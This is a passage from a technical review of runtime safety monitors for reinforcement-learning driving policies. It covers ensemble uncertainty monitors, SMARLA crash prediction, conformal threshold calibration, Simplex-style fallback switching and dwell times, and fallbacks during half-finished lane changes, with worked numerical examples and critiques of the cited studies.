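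Collisions remain because the theorems behind CPSS limit the proximity cost but don't rule out crashes. The first theorem states that every action the car carries out has a cost within the current limit. The second states that the total cost then stays within the budget if the sum of the limits does not exceed the budget. The cost depends on the distance to the nearest vehicle, but a distance that is harmless at equal speeds can be fatal when a car approaches 10 m/s faster. The monitor also has to estimate the cost before the other drivers have moved.

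The theorem also assumes that some action within the limit always exists. In the tests, the monitor picked the least risky of a few commands, but nothing ensures that this command is within the limit. If a neighbouring car cuts in while another follows closely, braking, accelerating and changing lanes may all exceed the limit. CPSS then carries out one of them anyway, and its guarantee no longer applies.

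## Monitoring the policy's uncertainty

A monitor can also check the reliability of the policy's own estimates instead of the gaps between vehicles. A Q-value alone does not show how much experience supports it. Uncertainty monitors raise an alarm when the policy has too little relevant experience, or when its outputs resemble those that preceded earlier crashes. They do not calculate whether the manoeuvre is physically safe, so they need no assumed limits on how other drivers brake or swerve.

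### Disagreement between networks

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) trains ten Q-networks instead of one. Each network has its own memory of past driving, and each new step enters each memory with a probability of one half, so the networks learn the same task from different samples of experience. Their Q-values should be similar in situations that resemble many in the samples, but can differ in situations that resemble few, because each network then has to extrapolate.

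Different samples may not create enough disagreement, because networks of the same design can extrapolate in similar ways. Each network therefore has a partner, a second network whose random starting weights never change. The partner is called a randomised prior function. For any situation and action, the Q-value from network $k$ is

$$Q_k = f_k + \beta\, p_k$$

where $f_k$ is the output of the network that learns, $p_k$ is the output of its fixed partner and $\beta$ sets the partner's weight. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum matches the learning target, so in familiar situations $f_k$ cancels whatever random amount $p_k$ contributes. In an unfamiliar situation the network has not learned to do this, and ten different random amounts remain in the ten Q-values.

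The monitor measures the disagreement about each action with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the Q-values divided by their mean $\mu$. The controller then takes the action with the highest mean among those whose disagreement is below a threshold:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\sigma(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \mu(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_v(s,a) < c_{\text{safe}}$$

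If no action passes, the vehicle stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

Here is an invented example with five networks:

| Action | Q-values from the five networks | Mean | Standard deviation | $c_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 60.2, 59.5, 60.8, 60.0, 59.5 | 60.0 | 0.49 | 0.008 |
| Change left | 66, 52, 61, 70, 56 | 61.0 | 6.5 | 0.107 |

Without the monitor, the car would move to the left lane, because that action has the higher mean. With a threshold of 0.02, the monitor rejects the lane change and the car continues in its lane.

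Dividing by the mean makes the monitor stricter when the mean is close to zero, even if the spread is unchanged. If the Q-values for "continue" had the same spread but averaged 6 instead of 60, their $c_v$ would be 0.08 and the monitor would reject that action too. The formula also gives a negative ratio when the mean is negative, which passes any positive threshold, so a designer should divide by the mean's absolute value.

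### The highway experiment

Hoel, Wolff and Laine trained their networks in the SUMO simulator to drive a 16 m truck and trailer on a one-way road with three lanes. The truck could reach 25 m/s. It shared the road with 25 cars whose desired speeds ranged from 15 to 35 m/s, with slower cars placed ahead of it and faster ones behind. The simulated drivers did not cooperate with lane changes. A lane change took four seconds, and the policy could not abort it.

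In this familiar traffic, the ten networks had only a small advantage over an ordinary DQN. They earned slightly more reward and performed more consistently, while the DQN still crashed occasionally late in training. Both policies soon learned to avoid collisions by braking, and later to overtake, and both earned more reward than SUMO's rule-based driver. Five million training steps took 72 hours for the ten networks and 36 for the DQN.

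The uncertainty test was switched off in those comparisons. To choose its threshold, the team looked at how much the networks disagreed about the actions they chose in familiar traffic. After about four million steps $c_v$ settled near 0.01 with little variation, so they set the threshold at 0.02. They then put the trained policies into situations that had never occurred in training:

| Situation | Ordinary DQN | Ten networks, no uncertainty test | Ten networks with the test |
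|---|---|---|---|
| A car has stopped 300 m ahead and slow traffic blocks the next lane | Brakes too late and crashes | Keep their speed and crash | Brake hard and stop in time |
| A car approaches at 55 m/s in the lane to the left | Changes lanes and causes a crash | Change lanes and cause a crash | Brake gently and change lanes once the car has passed |

The middle column shows that training ten networks did not by itself improve decisions, because they too gave the highest Q-values to the actions that led to the crash. In the first situation, the truck's sensors detected the stopped car at 200 m, the networks' disagreement immediately exceeded the threshold, and the fallback action began. Braking at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s takes 78 m, so the truck had ample room to stop. The gentlest option, braking at 1 m/s², would have taken 312 m.

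The second result was much closer, with the networks' disagreement just above 0.025 for changing lanes and 0.015 for gentle braking. A threshold of 0.03 might have allowed the fatal lane change. Oncoming traffic was far easier to detect, with a $c_v$ above 0.2, but training on a one-way road includes no oncoming traffic.

Each of these tests demonstrates a single situation. They don't measure the collision rate in unfamiliar traffic or how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary driving.

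### Rare events and the choice of threshold

In a companion study, *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) used the same method to drive a car across intersections and counted the collisions. The other cars had desired speeds of 8 to 12 m/s in training and up to 20 m/s in the tests. At the higher speeds, the uncertainty test prevented most but not all collisions, and the car used its fallback action in more drives as the traffic got faster.

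The test also prevented every collision in the 100 test drives with familiar traffic. In one of these drives, without the monitor, the car braked too late to avoid a crash. The networks' disagreement rose well before the impact. According to the team, such situations are rare even in familiar traffic, so the learning networks have had little chance to learn to cancel the outputs of their partner networks there. The method can therefore also reveal gaps in the policy's experience of ordinary traffic.

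This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the team chose the threshold after looking at the disagreement in the same kind of test drives. The threshold was 0.2, ten times the highway value, so a setting that works for one task is a poor guide to the right setting for another. The team says that finding a systematic way to set the threshold is an open problem.

A threshold that rarely causes a false alarm on any single decision can still cause frequent false alarms while driving. The intersection policy made four decisions a second, so if one decision in a thousand triggered a false alarm, the car would brake unnecessarily about every four minutes.

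### Learning the signs of a coming crash

Disagreement shows that experience is missing, but not whether a crash is likely. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) trains a monitor to predict crashes directly from a single network's Q-values. The monitor doesn't need the policy's weights, its training data or the positions of other cars.

It begins by sorting situations into groups. For each action $a$ in a situation $s$, it divides the Q-value by a constant $d$ and rounds up to a whole number:

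$$g_a(s) = \lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil$$

Two situations belong to the same group if these whole numbers match for every action. With $d$ = 0.2, Q-values of 0.85 and 0.93 both become 5, while 1.05 becomes 6. On the highway task, this method sorted 115,730 recorded situations into 136 groups.

The team then let the policy drive from random starting points and labelled each drive safe or unsafe. For every drive, the monitor receives a list of 136 ones and zeros showing which groups the car has visited so far. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns from these lists to estimate the probability that the drive will end in a crash. In use, the monitor updates the estimate at every step, calculates a 95% confidence interval from the variation among the trees, and raises an alarm when the upper end reaches 50%.

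Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on three simulated tasks, each with a DQN policy and 1,000 test runs. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole and must not leave its track. In Mountain-Car, an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley and must not cross the left edge. In the third task, a car drives on a three-lane highway for up to 30 steps and must avoid collisions.

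| Task | Violations predicted | Runs with a false alarm | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The highway result is by far the weakest. The monitor missed 32% of the crashes, and more than half of its alarms were false. The paper's overall precision and recall for this task are around 97%, but those averages include the safe drives, which made up 94% of the test. If each drive with an alarm counts as a predicted crash, the monitor classified 935 of the 1,000 drives correctly. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have classified 941 correctly, which mainly shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure when crashes are rare.

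The alarm sometimes came only one step before the crash. The team let every drive continue after the alarm, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 40 crashes a fallback controller could have prevented.

Changing the alarm rule to reduce false alarms increases missed crashes, and vice versa. Raising the alarm only when the lower end of the confidence interval reached 50% cut false alarms on the highway from 46 to 38. A probability threshold of 25% gave earlier warnings and fewer missed crashes than a threshold of 50%, but more false alarms.

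False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms as the policy improves. The highway policy crashed in 5.9% of drives. If a better policy crashed once in 10,000 drives and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise about 720 false alarms for every crash it predicted.

SMARLA has little protection against unfamiliar traffic. If a situation falls into a group that never occurred in the monitor's training, the monitor ignores it and relies on the groups that did. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the run instead, but decided against it because new groups were rare in their tests. New groups would presumably be more common in unfamiliar traffic, where a warning matters most. Retraining the policy changes its Q-values, so the monitor would then need new training data too.

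### Setting the threshold from past failures

Conformal calibration replaces a hand-picked alarm threshold with one that comes with a statistical limit on the share of failures that occur without an alarm. The idea is related to the error margins of conformal reachability. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) developed the method in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* for a taxiing aircraft that estimates its position on the runway from camera images. It works with any score that tends to rise when something is wrong, so it could also set a threshold for the disagreement between Q-networks.

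Suppose engineers have recordings of many drives, 99 of which contain a serious mistake by the policy. From each of these 99 drives they keep one number, the monitor's score at the first moment of the mistake. For a new situation, the monitor counts how many of the 99 scores are higher than the current one. Leaving ties aside, it raises an alarm if

$$\frac{\text{number of past scores above the current score} + 1}{|A| + 1} \le 1 - \delta$$

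where $|A|$ is the number of past mistakes, here 99, and $\delta$ is the share of missed alarms the engineers will accept. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the condition holds when at most 94 past scores are higher. The threshold is therefore the fifth-lowest of the 99. If the five lowest scores are 0.012, 0.015, 0.019, 0.022 and 0.024, the monitor raises an alarm at 0.024.

The guarantee follows from a simple fact about ranks. If the next mistake comes from the same source as the 99 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the five lowest places, which has a probability of 5%. Sinha and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound that also allows for a change in conditions:

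$$P(\text{missed alarm} \mid \text{mistake}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{|A|+1} + \text{TV}$$

In the example, the first two terms add up to 6%. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the mistakes in future drives differ from those in the recordings. It is zero if nothing has changed and one if the two have nothing in common.

Keeping one score per drive matters because successive moments in a drive resemble each other, so a thousand scores from one drive would be much less informative than a thousand from separate drives. The drives must also be independent and come from the same conditions as future ones. If a fifth of future mistakes involve a kind of driver who never appeared in the recordings, TV can be as high as 0.2 and the guaranteed limit rises from 6% to 26%. Engineers generally can't calculate TV in advance, so the guarantee is weakest for the unfamiliar traffic that the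 monitor is supposed to detect.

The method also needs enough recorded mistakes. For the monitor to do better than raise an alarm all the time, the number of recorded mistakes, $|A|$, must exceed $1/\delta - 1$, where $\delta$ is the missed-alarm rate. A rate of one in a thousand therefore requires at least 1,000 mistakes. A good policy makes few, and those collected in a simulator may not resemble mistakes on the road.

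The guarantee says nothing about false alarms. A useless score satisfies it too, by triggering an alarm in nearly every drive.

The score worked well in the aircraft test. Sinha and colleagues trained the camera network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then simulated rain, snow and darkness. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The missed-alarm rate stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that ended in an alarm would otherwise have failed; in the rest, the aircraft stopped unnecessarily. The score may work less well for lane changing, because heavy rain changes a whole camera image, while a driver who intends to close a gap may change nothing in a list of distances and speeds until it is too late.

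### When the networks agree and are wrong

The networks can agree and still be wrong, because all ten learn from the same simulator and the same reward. If every simulated driver brakes to let the controlled car in, all ten will predict that the car behind will brake. A human driver who won't brake can approach at a speed and distance seen in training. The networks then receive the same inputs as they would for a simulated driver, so no score calculated from those inputs can distinguish the two until the human driver moves differently.

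A familiar situation can also be dangerous. In the earlier example of a cut-in that ends in a crash one time in 25, the average reward was 92 points. Ten perfectly trained networks would all output 92, so their disagreement would be zero and the monitor would approve the manoeuvre every time.

Some recent designs address the second problem by having each network predict the whole range of possible returns instead of the average. They can then separate disagreement caused by missing data (epistemic uncertainty) from randomness in the traffic itself (aleatoric uncertainty). Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, combine the two as

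$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{epi}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{ale}}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ is the standard deviation, across five networks, of the average return in the worst quarter of outcomes, and $\sigma_{\text{ale}}$ is the typical spread within that quarter. For the cut-in, $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ is zero but $\sigma_{\text{ale}}$ is 73 points. However, $\sigma_{\text{ale}}$ also reflects harmless failures. Waiting for a larger gap has a $\sigma_{\text{ale}}$ of 49 points because it makes the car miss its goal in one drive out of ten.

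The usual reply to both objections is that an uncertainty monitor should complement a physical check. In the highway study, Hoel and colleagues say that a real vehicle would probably still need an underlying safety layer, and that the uncertainty test could reduce how often that layer intervenes. They also suggest using the disagreement to choose situations for further training, which requires no guarantee.

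Physical checks might have handled the speeding car in the experiment. With the truck at 25 m/s and the car at 55 m/s, the minimum-gap rule from the previous chapter requires a gap of 105 m, and the formula in UN Regulation 79 requires 187 m. Either would have blocked the lane change while the car was close behind. An uncertainty monitor is more useful when the physical check has no rule for the situation, or when the check's assumptions about drivers or sensors are wrong and the input is also unfamiliar to the policy as a result.

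A second monitor helps less if it tends to miss the same dangers as the first. Suppose a distance check misses 10% of dangerous lane changes and an uncertainty monitor misses 32%, the share of crashes that SMARLA missed. If the misses are unrelated, only 3.2% get past both monitors. If the uncertainty monitor misses everything that the distance check misses, 10% still get past both. Both monitors usually depend on the same sensors, so both are likely to miss a car that the sensors fail to detect. The second monitor also adds its own false alarms.

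Li and colleagues connect the two kinds of check more closely. Their system filters the policy's steering and acceleration through a control barrier function and adjusts the filter's strictness to the policy's uncertainty. They argue that a switch with a fixed threshold works in some situations but fails in others. In their tests at intersections without traffic lights, a rival method that switches to a recovery policy at a threshold got stuck in 42% of drives.

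The proposed system had collisions or broke traffic rules in 4.5% to 5.8% of ordinary drives, depending on the version, compared with 11.5% for the best competing method and 21.1% for a plain learned policy. In denser traffic, the rates were 7.9% to 8.8% for the proposed system, 15.8% for the best competing method and 35.3% for the plain policy. The system also trains the policy to avoid the worst outcomes, so these results don't isolate the benefit of measuring uncertainty.

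The adjustment makes the filter stricter than its standard setting only when the uncertainty is above the 95th percentile. Below that level it makes the filter more permissive, so the physical check is weaker in most situations. If the networks agree but are wrong, the car has less protection than an unadjusted filter would give it. A design that only tightened the filter would avoid this, but the car would drive more cautiously.

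### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Newer monitors use more information from the policy, but there is no clear evidence that they catch a larger share of failures. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) is the most promising of the recent studies. It trains a small predictor on an already trained driving policy's internal representations of nearby road users, the controlled car and the road, without changing the policy. In Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, this predictor distinguished the moments before a failure from other moments better than the runtime monitors it was compared with, and it warned earlier. Like SMARLA, it learns from recorded failures, so it may do less well on new kinds of failure.

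*Centaur* (2025) compared several uncertainty measures for a planner that turns sensor data directly into a path. The best measure identified 62.8% of the planner's failures. SMARLA had identified 68% of highway crashes two years earlier, and Zolfagharian and colleagues cite an older camera-based monitor that identified 77% of safety violations up to six seconds ahead. The tasks, definitions of failure and false-alarm rates differ, so without a shared test these figures can't establish whether monitors have improved or declined.

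Driving has also improved only modestly when nothing but the uncertainty measure changed. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simple rule based on the spread of the planned paths raised the driving score in the CARLA simulator by 1.7%.

A low missed-alarm rate can require the fallback to run most of the time. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) provides the clearest measurement, from a power grid. It describes a monitor that switches from a learned controller to a conventional optimiser when uncertainty is high. With a missed-alarm target of 10%, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of test runs. Relaxing the target to 20% reduced this to 61.5%. Such frequent takeovers may be acceptable when the fallback is a good controller that only needs more computing time.

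In a car, the fallback is usually a much more cautious driving policy. *Centaur* found that switching to such a fallback lowered the driving score, whichever uncertainty measure triggered the switch. The measure that identified the most failures also triggered the fallback most often, and it scored lower than a less accurate measure.

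## Handing control to a fallback controller and back

The drawbacks of a fallback controller depend on what it can do, when it takes over and when it gives control back. In the standard design, the Simplex architecture, a switch gives control to either the unverified policy or a verified fallback, such as the cruise control in the Munich study. Engineers introduced this architecture in the 1990s as a safe way to upgrade the control software of running machines.

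### Switching while the fallback can still recover

Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call the set of situations from which the fallback can keep the system safe its recoverable region, $R$. Let $f(s,a)$ be the situation one decision period after action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\beta(s)$ be the fallback's own action. The region contains no collisions, and the fallback never leaves it:

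$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \beta(s)) \in R$$

The switch accepts the policy's action $a$ only if $f(s,a)$, the car's state one period later, also lies in $R$. If it tested only the current state, it could hand control to the fallback controller too late.

Suppose the controlled car drives at 30 m/s towards a stationary lorry, the fallback brakes at 8 m/s², and the policy makes one decision per second. Stopping takes $30^2/(2 \times 8)$ = 56 m. The policy proposes to continue at the same speed:

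| Gap now | Gap after one more second | Distance needed to stop | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 60 m | 56 m | The policy may continue |
| 60 m | 30 m | 56 m | The fallback must brake now |

If the fallback brakes at 60 m, the car stops with about 4 m to spare. Because 60 m is enough, a switch that tested only the current gap would let the policy drive for another second. The fallback would then start braking 30 m from the lorry, and the car would hit it at 20.5 m/s (74 km/h).

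Whether the check passes also depends on the proposed action. At 90 m, "continue" passes but "faster" fails, because a second of accelerating at 3 m/s² would leave a gap of 58.5 m, less than the 68 m the car would then need to stop.

Checking more often lets the policy keep control for longer. At a steady 30 m/s, the policy can drive until the gap shrinks to 86 m with one check per second, or to 59 m with ten.

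Phan and colleagues list three ways to carry out the test. The switch can shrink the recoverable region by the largest change possible in one period, simulate one period, or compute every state that the system could reach in that period. A simulation is enough for a stationary lorry, but a moving vehicle nearby could do several things in the next second, so the switch needs one of the other two methods. Which states are unsafe also depends on the road. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) contrasts a city street, where pedestrians may cross, with a motorway. An uncertainty alarm can also trigger the switch, but it does not show that the fallback can still recover.

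### Simplex-Drive and the SUMO study

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applied the architecture to lane changing. In the paper's Simplex-Drive system, a DRL policy drives until a verified mode manager hands control to a fallback based on velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision with another road user. The fallback chooses a velocity outside that set.

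Suppose the controlled car is driving at 25 m/s and is about to move left. A car in the left lane is 20 m behind it, driving at 30 m/s. Both cars are 5 m long, and the sideways gap between them is 1.7 m. The rear car reaches the controlled car's rear bumper after four seconds and has fully passed it after six. If the controlled car moves left at 0.9 m/s, it enters the other car's path after 1.9 seconds and the two collide at four seconds, so this velocity belongs to the velocity obstacle. If it moves left at less than 0.28 m/s, the rear car passes first. The controlled car could also speed up to 30 m/s, and the rear car would then never catch up.

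The basic method assumes that the other car keeps its current velocity. If the controlled car moved over 20 m ahead of the rear car at the same speed, and the rear driver then accelerated at 2 m/s², the gap would close in 4.5 seconds. The method also assumes that the controlled car changes velocity instantly. At 3 m/s², speeding up from 25 to 30 m/s takes 1.7 seconds, and the rear car gains about 4 m in that time. A fallback that recalculates several times a second can correct for much of this, but to guarantee safety it needs accurate positions and limits on how hard other drivers accelerate and brake.

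The team formally proved that Simplex-Drive is correct and tested it in simulated lane changes in dense traffic. They report that it "can always ensure operation safety" without sacrificing performance, even when the policy strays from safe behaviour. The proof can support "always" only for traffic that satisfies its assumptions. Simulation cannot support it, because the rule of three gives an upper bound on the crash rate that stays above zero after any number of crash-free drives.

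The claim about performance is also surprising, since the Munich monitor made its car miss more goals. The difference may be because a basic velocity obstacle rules out much less space than set-based prediction, as it accounts for only one future movement per car instead of all permitted ones. If so, part of the performance would come from a weaker guarantee.

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Assurance of Learning-Based Lane Changing Control for Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, built a similar system and tested it on motorway scenarios in the SUMO simulator with varying traffic volumes. A decision module monitors the learned controller's output and switches to a controller that is safe by construction. Their proof of collision avoidance applies to the decision module. They claim "a considerable level of efficiency", which is more modest and easier to believe than the claim for Simplex-Drive.

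Both studies support the design, but neither is a demanding test of it. A collision-free run in SUMO does not show that human drivers stay within the limits the proof assumes. The studies may also not be independent, because both list an author named Qiang Wang.

### Giving control back

In the original Simplex architecture, the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. On a motorway, a single rejected lane change could then leave the car behind a slow lorry for the rest of the trip. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design adds a rule for returning control to the policy.

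The minimum requirement is that the switch would not reject the policy's action straight away. This keeps the car safe but allows repeated switching. In the lorry example, suppose the gap is 86 m when the switch first rejects "continue", and the policy gets control back whenever "continue" passes the test:

| Second | Gap at the start | Speed at the start | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 m | 30 m/s | Fallback brakes |
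| 2 | 60 m | 22 m/s | Policy continues |
| 3 | 38 m | 22 m/s | Fallback brakes |
| 4 | 20 m | 14 m/s | Fallback brakes |
| 5 | 10 m | 6 m/s | Policy continues |
| 6 | 4 m | 6 m/s | Fallback brakes to a stop |

The car brakes three times and stops just under 2 m from the lorry. Passengers would find the repeated braking unpleasant, and a driver behind could easily misread it.

Phan and colleagues propose two stricter rules for returning control. The first simulates the policy for several steps and returns control only if the switch would not intervene in any of them. In the table, this rule would keep the fallback in control at the start of second 2, because the simulation would show the next intervention one second later. The second returns control only when the system is far enough from the switching boundary. The paper's formula for this rule uses the largest distance to a state where the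 switch would intervene, but it should use the smallest. In their experiments, the exact choice of steps or distance made little difference. In traffic, the first rule's simulation would also have to predict other drivers, so its result is less certain than with a stationary lorry.

Neural Simplex also retrains the policy while the fallback drives. The policy runs in "shadow mode", proposing actions that never reach the car. A simulation calculates where each action would have led, and the learner penalises those the switch would reject. The aim is for the policy to get control back without repeating the same mistake.

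Phan and colleagues tested the penalty on a pendulum-balancing task. They trained policies with two learning algorithms for a million steps each and tested them from 1,000 starting positions. When training replaced rejected actions with the fallback's and recorded only the replacements, the policy proposed an unrecoverable action in every test run. With the penalty, it never proposed one. This fits the Munich result in which policies trained behind a mask often crashed once the mask was removed.

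Retraining on the road is harder to justify because the simulated outcomes depend on a model of other drivers. A poor retrained policy would trigger the fallback more often, but the safety proof would still hold because it covers the fallback and the switch regardless of the policy's output.

### Minimum dwell times

A simpler way to prevent repeated switching is to require the fallback to stay in control for a minimum dwell time after taking over. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, show that this can have drawbacks. They worked with a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement 2 m wide. Its learned controller may drive at up to 1 m/s. The fallback steers towards a point 1 m ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s.

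The team found the recoverable region by simulating the fallback about 1.19 million times, from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths. Within the region, the robot strayed at most 0.681 m from its path. In one control period of 0.05 seconds it can move 0.05 m, so they subtracted that distance and set the switching limit to 0.631 m. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, and this became the dwell time $T_d$. If the fallback took over at time $t_0$, the learned controller can drive again only when

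$$t \ge t_0 + T_d \quad \text{and} \quad f(s,a) \in R$$

They then simulated each controller 30 times on a course with sharp corners:

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, fully trained | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Learned, training stopped early | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Simplex with the fully trained controller | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
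| Simplex with the undertrained controller | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within the 1 m limit, but the robot was hardly faster than with the fallback alone. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6.2 m during the dwell time, and the straight sections were only 7.5 or 10 m long, so after one switch at a corner the fallback drove most of the next straight. On a gently curving course, the fully trained controller averaged almost the same speed under Simplex (0.543 m/s) as alone (0.544 m/s) because the fallback was hardly needed.

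Both Simplex versions also strayed further than the predicted 0.681 m. The team attributes the larger deviation to sharp turns that the simulations of the fallback had not covered. The robot stayed within its limit only because the limit was well above the prediction. The team also tried the system on a real robot, but these measurements come from simulation.

The dwell time of 12.45 seconds is specific to this robot, but a similar one would be very restrictive on a motorway. The highD test drives last about twelve seconds, so one early intervention would leave the fallback in control for the rest of the drive. Jäger and colleagues suggest an average dwell time instead, which permits some quick returns as long as switches are far enough apart on average. This would give the learned controller more driving time but require closer monitoring of each return.

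Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) use several fallbacks to reduce this drawback in their follow-up study, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They calculate recoverable regions and dwell times for each fallback before the robot drives. While the robot drives, the switch combines the regions that apply to the current conditions and can change fallbacks to recover sooner. A decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The system stayed safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults, and the team also ran it on the physical robot.

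Not every recent system has a verified fallback. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) uses two-way switching with a driving model that plans from camera images and text. Its fallback is the CARLA simulator's rule-based traffic manager, which, unlike a real car, has both a detailed map and the exact state of every road user.

### A half-finished lane change

Most simple fallbacks are designed for a car that is in one lane, but halfway through a lane change the car obstructs traffic in two. A car 1.9 m wide that moves from one 3.6 m lane to the next in four seconds, at a steady sideways speed, occupies part of both lanes for about 2.1 seconds.

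Halfway through a lane change, the fallback controller can complete the change, return to the old lane or brake. Completing the change clears the old lane after 1.1 seconds. Returning takes 2.0 seconds to clear the new lane, because the car first has to reverse its sideways movement (at an assumed acceleration of 2 m/s²).

Now suppose that a car in the new lane is 25 m behind and drives at 35 m/s, while the controlled car drives at 25 m/s. The consequences are:

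| Fallback's action | Consequence for the car behind |
|---|---|
| Complete the lane change | It must brake at 3.3 m/s² after a reaction time of one second |
| Return to the old lane | It passes with 5 m to spare when the lane clears, without braking |
| Brake at 4 m/s² across the line | It must brake at 11.5 m/s² after a reaction time of one second |

Returning looks best only if the old lane is still free. A driver in that lane may close the gap after seeing the car leave, and returning would then cause a side collision. There may also be a slow vehicle ahead, which is often the reason for changing lanes. If a lorry 20 m ahead drives at 15 m/s, the returning car reaches it in two seconds unless the car also brakes. Braking at 2.6 m/s² while returning would avoid both the lorry and the fast car, but by less than a metre each. Completing the lane change would clear the lorry by 9 m, but it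 relies on the driver behind to brake.

Completing the lane change is unsafe when the driver behind in the new lane cannot or will not brake in time, when the car ahead in that lane brakes hard, or when someone from the far side enters the same gap. Braking suits a danger ahead when the followers in both lanes are far enough back. Braking alone leaves the car across the line and does nothing to avoid a car alongside. Before the car crosses the line, it can usually just hold its sideways position, because it still fits in its own lane.

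So no single response is safe in every case. The 2020 Munich monitor removes the choice by ruling out aborted lane changes. The minimum-gap rule of Nageshrao and colleagues makes the car steer back to its old lane, but does not account for a following car that has moved closer in that lane.

Blending the two controllers would make this problem worse. A blending design avoids sudden switches by mixing the commands of the policy and the fallback:

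$$u = (1-\sigma)\,u_{\text{policy}} + \sigma\,u_{\text{fallback}}$$

where $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as danger approaches. In their 2026 study, Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel each other out. If the policy steers left to finish the lane change and the fallback steers right to return, an equal mixture keeps the car on the line.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, offer a more promising approach. It does not require a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. At each step, an unverified fallback proposes a whole sequence of commands that begins with the policy's chosen action. The sequence must end in an invariably safe state, for example stopped at the roadside. The switch then checks this particular sequence:

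1. If the sequence is safe, the switch stores it and the car carries out its first command.
2. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the car carries out the next command of the last stored sequence.

In a lane change, the car may start moving left only once it has a checked plan that begins with that move. If a later plan fails the check halfway across, the car follows the rest of the earlier one, which might complete the change or return to the original lane. The car therefore never reaches the lane line without a plan for leaving it. The safety proof is that the car starts with a safe plan and the switch replaces it only with another safe one, so every command comes from a safe plan, even if both the policy and the fallback are faulty.

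The proof assumes that the switch's check is correct and covers every disturbance, which in traffic means every permitted movement of nearby cars. A stored sequence also cannot adapt if a nearby car makes room or closes the gap. In dense traffic, few stored sequences would pass this check, so the system would reject most lane changes. Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated groups of robots and F-16 aircraft.

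*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) divides the fallback into two layers. The first still tries to complete the manoeuvre safely, and the second only avoids collisions. In a simulated test, the controlled car was accelerating towards a stopping place on the other side of a neighbouring lane when the car ahead braked, which violated one of the first layer's assumptions. The second layer took over and braked in the original lane. When the car ahead stopped braking after 3.5 seconds, the first layer regained control. The controlled car then merged ahead of a neighbour in one run, and braked and merged behind it in another. The design therefore interrupts the manoeuvre only for as long as necessary, but the proof still depends on the second layer's assumptions about other drivers.

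### Checking the route as well

A fallback controller can avoid every collision and still make the car miss its motorway exit. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, propose a monitor that also checks whether the car can still complete its route. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the road's edge, enter a restricted area, or no longer be able to reach its checkpoints and goal with the remaining fuel.

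The main test used highway-env and a rule-based planner, not a learned policy. Tsai and Hariri introduced faults into the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, entering a restricted area or losing too much time. They ran 108 drives with each type of monitor:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Drives that entered a restricted area | Fallback activations per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0 |
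| Route rules, current state only | 0.44 | 0.29 | 30.3 |
| Collision risk, looking ahead | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| Collision avoidance by velocity (ORCA) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 49.6 |
| Simplex, adapted from Simplex-Drive | 0.44 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Collision risk and route, looking ahead | 0.73 | 0.15 | 5.4 |

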